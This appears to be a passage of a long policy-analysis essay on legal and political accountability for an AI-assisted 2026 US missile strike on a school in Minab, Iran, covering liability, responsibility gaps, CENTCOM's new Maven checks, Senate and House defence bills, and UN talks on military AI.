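The last step in the reasoning about Minab is the weakest. An indiscriminate attack, such as the random shelling of a town, is usually one that the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective. In this case the attacker aimed the missiles at one building. One could argue that a force that has not found out what a building is for has not aimed at a military objective. But recklessness also requires that someone was aware of the risk, and a failure to check doesn't show who was.

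Some international lawyers critical of Washington were not persuaded by the UN fact-finding mission's war crimes analysis. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes it even though the paper calls the whole attack on Iran a crime of aggression and says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during it. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) likewise argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

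The finding also covered a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, where missiles that scatter tungsten pellets killed 22 people. CENTCOM denies responsibility for that attack. A White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious and said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it did "not give credibility to findings in this report" because the administration had left the council over its alleged bias. That charge is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which the mission accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people. Neither American statement, as AP quotes it, gives another explanation for the school strike.

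### The state

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do in war. A 1907 Hague convention, which the United States ratified, includes this rule and requires states to pay compensation for violations. Iran would have to prove that American forces fired the missiles and that the attack broke a rule. It could establish a breach of the duty to verify targets without proving what any particular officer was thinking.

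AI makes little difference to this proof. A government can't blame a program it chose to use any more than it could blame a bad map. There is also little doubt about who fired. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper said that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with US forces. The United States could still argue that it had done everything feasible, but the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings make that hard to defend.

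The United States has paid for similar errors before. In 1996, without admitting legal liability, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. It also paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The UN mission called for reparations over the 2026 strikes, but the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility for Minab.

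### The commander who approved the strike

To convict a commander of a war crime based on recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew of a serious risk of hitting civilians. The bypassed warnings are the best evidence of this, but they are ambiguous. A commander who read that the record of a military building was out of date might have thought that the equipment was gone and a missile would be wasted, not that children had moved in. The case would depend heavily on the exact wording of the warnings and on anything the commander knew about schools near Iranian bases.

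Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge. It falls under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members. A prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. Negligence is enough, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the accused intended to hit a school. The penalties are far lighter than for a war crime.

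The defence would probably deny that there was a duty to check again, relying on Bloomberg's report that a fresh vetting by the intelligence agencies was optional. Orenstein, however, reads the military's targeting manual as requiring current data and forbidding officers from simply accepting an inherited database label. Orenstein's reading and Bloomberg's report can both be true if the manual requires up-to-date information but lets the command decide how to get it.

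Targeting software could help either the prosecution or the defense. If Maven records who opened a target, how long they spent on it and which warnings they dismissed, a prosecutor would have evidence that paper folders rarely provide. But if superiors had told officers to rely on Maven, and it displayed the school as a valid target, an officer's belief in the target would look more reasonable. Orenstein worries that such a system may have "laundered" the old label, giving it a false appearance of analysis. The more firmly an institution vouches for its software, the more the legal case shifts from the officer who trusted it to the people who vouched for it.

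Orenstein also asks whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles once the first had hit. He counts three missiles, while the UN mission counts two. If, as seems likely, the crew launched them at the same time with fixed instructions, there was probably no time to reconsider. The relevant decision would then be the planner's choice to send more than one missile.

### The analysts and lawyers who vetted the target

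Article 57 covers people who plan an attack as well as those who order it, so it can apply to an analyst who prepares a target folder. It is harder to apply to someone who made a correct database entry years earlier, or who failed to update it in peacetime. An analyst who misreads a picture does not commit a war crime. A dereliction charge is possible, but only against someone in uniform, and the Defense Intelligence Agency employs many civilians.

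The analyst who noticed the change at Minab in 2019 bears the least responsibility. The people who later reviewed the site and kept the military label bear more, as does anyone who received the note and ignored it. Orenstein thinks a military lawyer could not have discovered the error from a folder based on the agency's label. He considers this a failure of the system, but a lawyer could still have asked how old the label was.

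Such errors usually end in discipline rather than a trial. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz but brought no criminal charges.

With AI, more people's work counts as a precaution. Bo writes that targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that feeding the system outdated data or setting it up badly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. An officer, an intelligence official or a company engineer could therefore be responsible without having seen the Minab folder. Investigators might struggle to identify that person, because such systems are hard to explain and trace. Bo suggests keeping better logs of each decision, including ones designed to reveal tampering.

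### The officials who set the pace

Hegseth pressed for faster use of AI and let the civilian harm programme shrink, but there is no public evidence that he knew of this building. The rule most likely to apply to a senior leader is command responsibility, under which a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the ICC's statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime, while a civilian superior must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Orenstein applies the civilian test to commanders, which makes generals seem harder to convict than they are.

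For either group, though, the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If CENTCOM's officers were merely careless, their superiors aren't criminally liable under this rule, even if the superiors' own decisions made carelessness much more likely. Military law wouldn't make Hegseth liable instead, because he is a civilian. The possible breach of federal law that the inspector general identified would normally lead to hearings and audits, not a prosecution.

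An unusual amount of the evidence about these decisions is public. Hegseth signed the January strategy, and the Pentagon published much of it. It would still be hard for a prosecutor to prove that a different policy would have saved the school, because that means showing that a full civilian harm team, or staff working from a shorter target list, would have caught this entry. Iran would not need to prove as much in a claim against the United States, because cuts to the staff who check targets are relevant evidence that the state did not do everything feasible.

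### The companies that supplied the software

International humanitarian law places few duties on companies themselves. An executive could in principle be guilty of aiding a war crime, but only if they knew their product would assist it. The ICC generally also requires that they intended it to. Amnesty International USA criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for telling Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran, and for pointing to the human who makes the final decision. His ignorance is believable, since Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses Claude, and it makes criminal liability very unlikely.

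Families might instead sue Palantir over a defect, for example if its screen hid the age of the record, but a very similar suit has failed. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the United States and the companies behind the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system, alleging that the system's design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims and held that the crew's mistake about the aircraft made no difference. Congress had kept the government immune from suits over combat in wartime, and the judges thought it made no sense for manufacturers to owe a duty of care to the people American forces attack.

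Another defence protects contractors that build equipment to the government's precise specifications and warn it of dangers they know about. This defence applies more readily to a custom-built platform than to a commercial language model that the Pentagon buys much as other customers do.

Contractors are therefore close to immune in American courts for civilian deaths in AI-assisted strikes, though not for everything they do in a war. In 2024 a Virginia jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators in Iraq, to pay $42 million to three former prisoners over abuse at Abu Ghraib. That case concerned torture, which no lawful order could authorise. A company that supplies approved software for a bombing campaign is in a much stronger legal position. Even if a court allowed victims' families to sue, they would need Maven's logs, which the government could withhold as state secrets.

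### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

Some philosophers fear that AI will leave nobody to blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that keep learning while in use. The makers can't predict what these machines will do and the users can't fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

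With decision-support software, a person still approves the strike, but many people may each make a small, excusable error that contributes to it. The analyst who first labelled the Minab building as military was right at the time. Planners trusted the official database, the lawyer trusted the target folder, and the commander trusted both. Maven passed on the label, but Palantir had not written it. Criminal courts judge each person's conduct and state of mind, and do not add one person's carelessness to another's. About 156 people could therefore die without anyone making an error serious enough for a court to punish.

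Software makes it harder to divide the blame. The preliminary inquiry reportedly attributed the strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". A Völkerrechtsblog post questions whether investigators can neatly separate human error from systems that shape what people see and how they decide.

Orenstein replies that a military can't delegate its duty to verify targets to an algorithm, and that a human must stay accountable at the point of approval. Bo's argument about configuration concerns an earlier stage, when people choose the data. On this view, whoever decided to rely on the system, connected it to an unreliable database or ran it with too few reviewers remains responsible for what followed. These people had more time to think than the officer who approved the strike.

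The reply is convincing about moral responsibility, and it matches the law on states. It is only partly convincing about criminal responsibility, because relying on flawed software is not a war crime unless the person at least knew of a serious risk that it would lead to attacks on civilians. This gap existed before AI. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew in the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing should not be held responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning would excuse most of the people involved at Minab. A commander who had seen and bypassed a warning would be harder to excuse, so the gap may be narrower in this case than in 1999.

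Crootof has long proposed that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war, even if no individual has committed a crime. States already owe reparations for their violations, but the families' more immediate problem is finding a court that will hear their claims.

### Which courts could act

| Court or body | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US court-martial | Try service members for dereliction or worse | The military decides whether to bring charges |
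| US federal criminal court | Try soldiers or civilians for war crimes | Proof of intent, and the Justice Department decides |
| US civil court | Order compensation | Immunity for combat in wartime |
| International Criminal Court | Try individuals | Neither the US nor Iran is a member |
| International Court of Justice | Order the US to make reparation | Both states must have consented |
| Courts in other countries | Try individuals for the gravest war crimes | The suspects and most of the evidence are in American hands |
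| UN fact-finding mission | Collect and publish evidence | It cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes |

Iran could give the ICC jurisdiction over crimes on its territory by making a declaration, without joining the court. It does not appear to have done so, and has a strong reason to hesitate, because the prosecutor could then investigate Iranian officials too. The UN Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

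It is harder for Iran to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, than it was after the *Vincennes* disaster. Iran's 1989 suit relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty in which both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty.

Iran may be pursuing a case in its own courts. On 29 November Press TV's *US committed ‘collection of international law violations’ during Minab school massacre* (2026) reported a lawyer's accusations against "the American and Zionist criminals" and listed "trial" among its keywords. Any trial would presumably take place without the accused, and few governments outside Iran would trust the verdict.

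American civil courts have been unwilling to second-guess a decision to bomb, even when the intelligence may have been wrong. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied these links and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case, ruling that judges can't review such a decision by the president.

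A federal war-crimes prosecution is legally possible but very unlikely. The War Crimes Act covers civilians as well as soldiers, but Orenstein notes that it excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. The act also lets the secretaries of defense and state advise the Justice Department on whether to prosecute, so Hegseth could advise on a case about his own department.

Courts-martial are the most realistic route to a criminal trial. They have clear jurisdiction over the officers involved, and the military already holds the interviews and logs that a prosecutor would need. The time limit for charging dereliction of duty is generally five years, so a later administration could charge them until early 2031, unless a president had pardoned them.

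## What the military, Congress and international bodies did by December 2026

No trial was in prospect, so any change in how American forces choose targets had to come from the Pentagon, Congress or pressure from other governments. By December, CENTCOM had changed Maven and its own review procedures, while the Pentagon continued to expand its use of AI. Congress had drafted rules but not passed them. The UN's treaty talks were about autonomous weapons, which neither the US nor Israel is known to have used in Iran.

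### More AI, at home and abroad

In March, while investigators were still working on Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The journalist Brian Hudson writes that the status is also meant to spread Maven across the military. He objects that the Pentagon made Maven permanent without any equally clear duty to slow down after a disaster. Permanence may help critics, because Congress can more easily attach conditions to an established programme than to an experiment.

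Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for expanding the military's use of AI before the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," he said, listing targeting cycles among the things AI improves (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). He also told the House Armed Services Committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. After the press revealed that an analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site had never reached commanders, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents. The Decoder describes the initiative as a step towards the automated checks that some targeting experts wanted.

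CENTCOM is also sharing the technology. According to The Washington Institute, it announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, the first the United States has set up with a single partner, and reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the rules for transferring military AI to other countries are still largely unclear. A partner could therefore receive software that speeds up targeting but lack the staff or no-strike lists needed to check its output. Israel has its own targeting software, and neither CENTCOM's new procedures nor the bills in Congress would bind its military.

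### CENTCOM's new checks

On 22 September The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described what CENTCOM had changed since Minab. Staff now follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have also made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more publicly available information about civilian activity near a target.

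The details of a check like this are not public, but it probably works roughly as follows. The software takes a site's coordinates, label and last review date from the official database. It then looks for newer evidence about the site, such as a recent satellite picture, the name on a public map or a website that gives the address. An image model compares the old and new pictures to detect new walls, entrances or play areas. A language model can identify the website as a primary school's. If any of this conflicts with the label "naval base", the software flags the target and an analyst decides what to do. All of these clues about the Minab school were available before 28 February.

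Investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, and CENTCOM has responded by adding more AI. The new check may still help, because it can bring in information that the target folder lacked. But it could make people less careful if they treat a target without a flag as one that somebody has cleared.

False alarms are the other danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 130 of 13,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that the check flags 80% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. Analysts would get about 750 flags, of which only 104 would be on wrong targets. With about six false alarms for every real one, they might start dismissing the real ones too. The other 26 wrong targets would have no flag and would look more likely to be correct than they did before the check.

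Commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the first strikes, and it is unclear whether a flag now keeps a target off the list until someone resolves it. The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. An analyst who uses Maven to establish that a building is a school must therefore get the official entry changed as well. Otherwise the discovery and the old label stay in separate systems, which is how the 2019 note was lost.

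Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told a conference on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Other summaries of Bloomberg's reporting mention only overreliance on the software. If Maven did recommend the site, it did more than display an old label, though the recommendation could have rested entirely on that label. Petraeus could still be right, since a person can approve a bad recommendation.

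### Whether anyone checks afterwards

CENTCOM's reported changes all apply before a strike, but Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the bigger gap comes after it. He told O'Connor that the main risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. A military can't tell whether its AI tools are helping unless it studies the results of operations that involve them.

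The American record supports him. CENTCOM could not say whether AI had contributed to the 2024 death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and as of July 2026 leaders had still not ordered the standard final intelligence review of the Minab strike. Such reviews would be harder in Iran, where American investigators cannot visit strike sites, but satellite pictures can often show whether a building matched its description in the target folder.

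Lewis also complained that militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians. CENTCOM's new flags partly address this, but they came only after about 120 children had died.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment is more concerned with what the bombing achieved. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He told O'Connor that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not show whether more strikes bring strategic success. He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

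Feldstein mainly criticizes the people who used AI, though the article's headline says AI "betrayed" Trump's war. Those people could reply that Iranian missile and drone attacks fell steeply in the first ten days, which is a military result and not just a count of strikes. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November, after more than 13,000 strikes. Nobody can know whether a slower campaign would have done better. But Hegseth had told the department in his January strategy to judge AI largely by speed and usage, and those measures would look good even in a war that was going badly.

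### The September hearing and earlier ones

Feldstein was also one of five witnesses at a hearing in Congress on 16 September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the others as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the list. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House, led by the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith. It can publicise a problem but cannot send a bill to the House floor.

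The hearing covered military AI in general. The commission's record includes an article on Israel's Lavender system and an August *New York Times* report about an entirely AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians. The witnesses' main warning, that human approval may not guarantee control, applies to both systems. The remedies are likely to differ, because a drone that chooses its own target needs limits on where and when it may operate, while an officer reviewing Lavender's list needs time and independent evidence.

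Committees with real power over the Pentagon had focused on its cuts to civilian protection staff. On 15 May members of the House Armed Services Committee questioned Army leaders about the inspector general's findings and accused the Pentagon of gutting its civilian harm programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Kelly of Arizona asked Admiral Brad Cooper whether he would reinstate staff if investigators found an error in the targeting process, according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. CENTCOM has since changed the process, which suggests it found errors. The published account of those changes mentions new software and procedures, but no new staff.

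### The Senate bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass a law because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. The group wanted the law to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force, a requirement that would presumably cover Maven.

The group also cites its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". The poll is weak evidence that the public opposed what happened in Iran, because even Admiral Cooper, who has always said that humans make the final decisions, could have agreed with the statement.

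Just Security compares six Senate bills. They came mostly from Democrats, though the Republican Tom Cotton sponsored one of them with Kelly.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from certain domestic surveillance, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Require certification and testing, and sort systems by how much human judgment they need |
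| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or type of engagement, and test systems with realistic numbers of civilians present |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, and keep audit records |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Require commanders to understand how a system is being used, and keep records of targeting decisions |
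| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study whether AI erodes the skills of the people who use it |

Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs is the one most like CENTCOM's new flags. It might not have stopped the Minab strike, because software that relies on an old record may report no uncertainty. Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a system whose error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. Several critics have asked for other versions of this standard.

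### The two defence bills

Parts of these proposals went into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military programmes and sets policy for them. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that it largely follows the bill by Democrats Coons and Reed, which the Republican majority accepted.

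The draft covers autonomous weapons and, according to Just Security, military AI used in targeting. It would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which in practice means being able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, make sure it complies with the law, and understand the situation in which they are using it. Staff would train to question and override the system's output. The draft also includes Slotkin's three bans, without the waiver.

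Two of the less prominent requirements might be the most useful. Systems would have to log the data and logic used to select targets, which might have let CENTCOM answer the question about al-Rawi. The Pentagon would also have to report failures and near misses to a central repository. Officials might leave Minab out, however, if they decided that Maven had worked correctly and only the record was wrong.

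Liang notes that the draft also broadly favours military AI and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds, which could leave too few people to carry out strict testing rules.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a looser version on 5 June. Sara Jacobs, who helped lead the House letter about Minab in March, promoted one of its provisions, which would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the provision's wording, which covers software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks, all of which Maven does.

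Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said a traditional planning staff has many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supported oversight, but thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. His worry is reasonable for limits on what software may do. It applies much less to a rule that staff must look at a recent picture of a building before bombing it, because that check would be sensible however good the software became.

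The House provision would close the gap that Jason DiNapoli, the Army lawyer, had identified in the directive. But it would leave the Pentagon to write most of the rules, and President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of the directive. The Senate's requirements are more specific and would have the force of law. The best compromise would combine them with the House's clear coverage of targeting software.

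### What the bills leave out

Even that compromise would not limit how quickly a military may approve targets. Just Security points out that none of the bills addresses the pace or scale of AI-enabled campaigns, although Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days. The bills require human judgment but do not specify how much time or independent information it needs. They also do not systematically require an assessment of likely civilian harm before the military starts using a system, or a review when AI contributes to civilian deaths in a strike. Congress has so far answered Lewis no better than CENTCOM has on this point.

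Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona proposed an amendment that would have filled part of the gap for Iran. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) would have given the Pentagon 60 days after the bill became law to report to Congress on the use of AI in planning, carrying out and evaluating the strikes between 28 February and 10 June. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. On 2 November, nearly eight months after senators had sent their own questions, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggested in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

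Hudson proposes a stronger measure, a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to stop using the system involved for comparable missions, have outsiders review the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. He argues that the House bill would not automatically require any of these steps. He borrows the rule from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new features once a service has failed too often.

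The rule could have mattered in Iran. Within a week of the Minab strike, American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, and CENTCOM later hit about 11,000 more targets. A commander would object that suspending Maven in the middle of a war could expose troops and cities to Iranian missiles, and that an enemy could exploit the rule by inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths. These are serious objections to suspending the whole platform, but a narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed sites with out-of-date records until someone rechecked them, and leave the military free to attack launchers. Officials would still have an incentive to avoid finding "credible evidence", so someone outside the chain of command should decide when the rule applies.

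At the start of December, Congress had not yet passed a final defence bill. The two chambers usually negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged them to include robust AI rules. Any rules in the final bill would come too late to affect the main bombing campaign in Iran.

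### The United Nations

Two UN discussions bear on the treaty that Anna Hehir called for. The older one, on autonomous weapons, takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. In April, Human Rights Watch told Irish legislators in its *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it was time for a new treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

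The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 166 to 3 for wider consultations on autonomous weapons, but those consultations could not produce binding rules by themselves. A new protocol to the convention enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it, so even one adopted at the 2026 conference could not have bound any state by December. It would not have covered Maven either, because the draft the experts were discussing in 2025 dealt with autonomous weapons.

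The newer discussion is broad enough to include decision support. In June 2026, governments and campaigners held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, under a General Assembly resolution, according to AI Catalog's *Human Rights Watch briefs UN on risks of AI*. Human Rights Watch's briefing for them begins with AI's role in deciding whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians, which are the decisions at issue in Iran. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations, so governments that want binding rules for systems like Maven would have to either widen the autonomous weapons talks, which could make consensus even harder, or start new ones.

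At the Security Council on 24 November, Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that new technology increases the risk of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties, and accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression, O'Connor reports. He wanted technology used for "exclusively peaceful purposes". Taken literally, that would rule out every military use of AI, including the warnings that kept aircrews away from missile batteries, and it would not much help diplomats decide how a targeting system should work. The United States can also veto any Council resolution on the subject.
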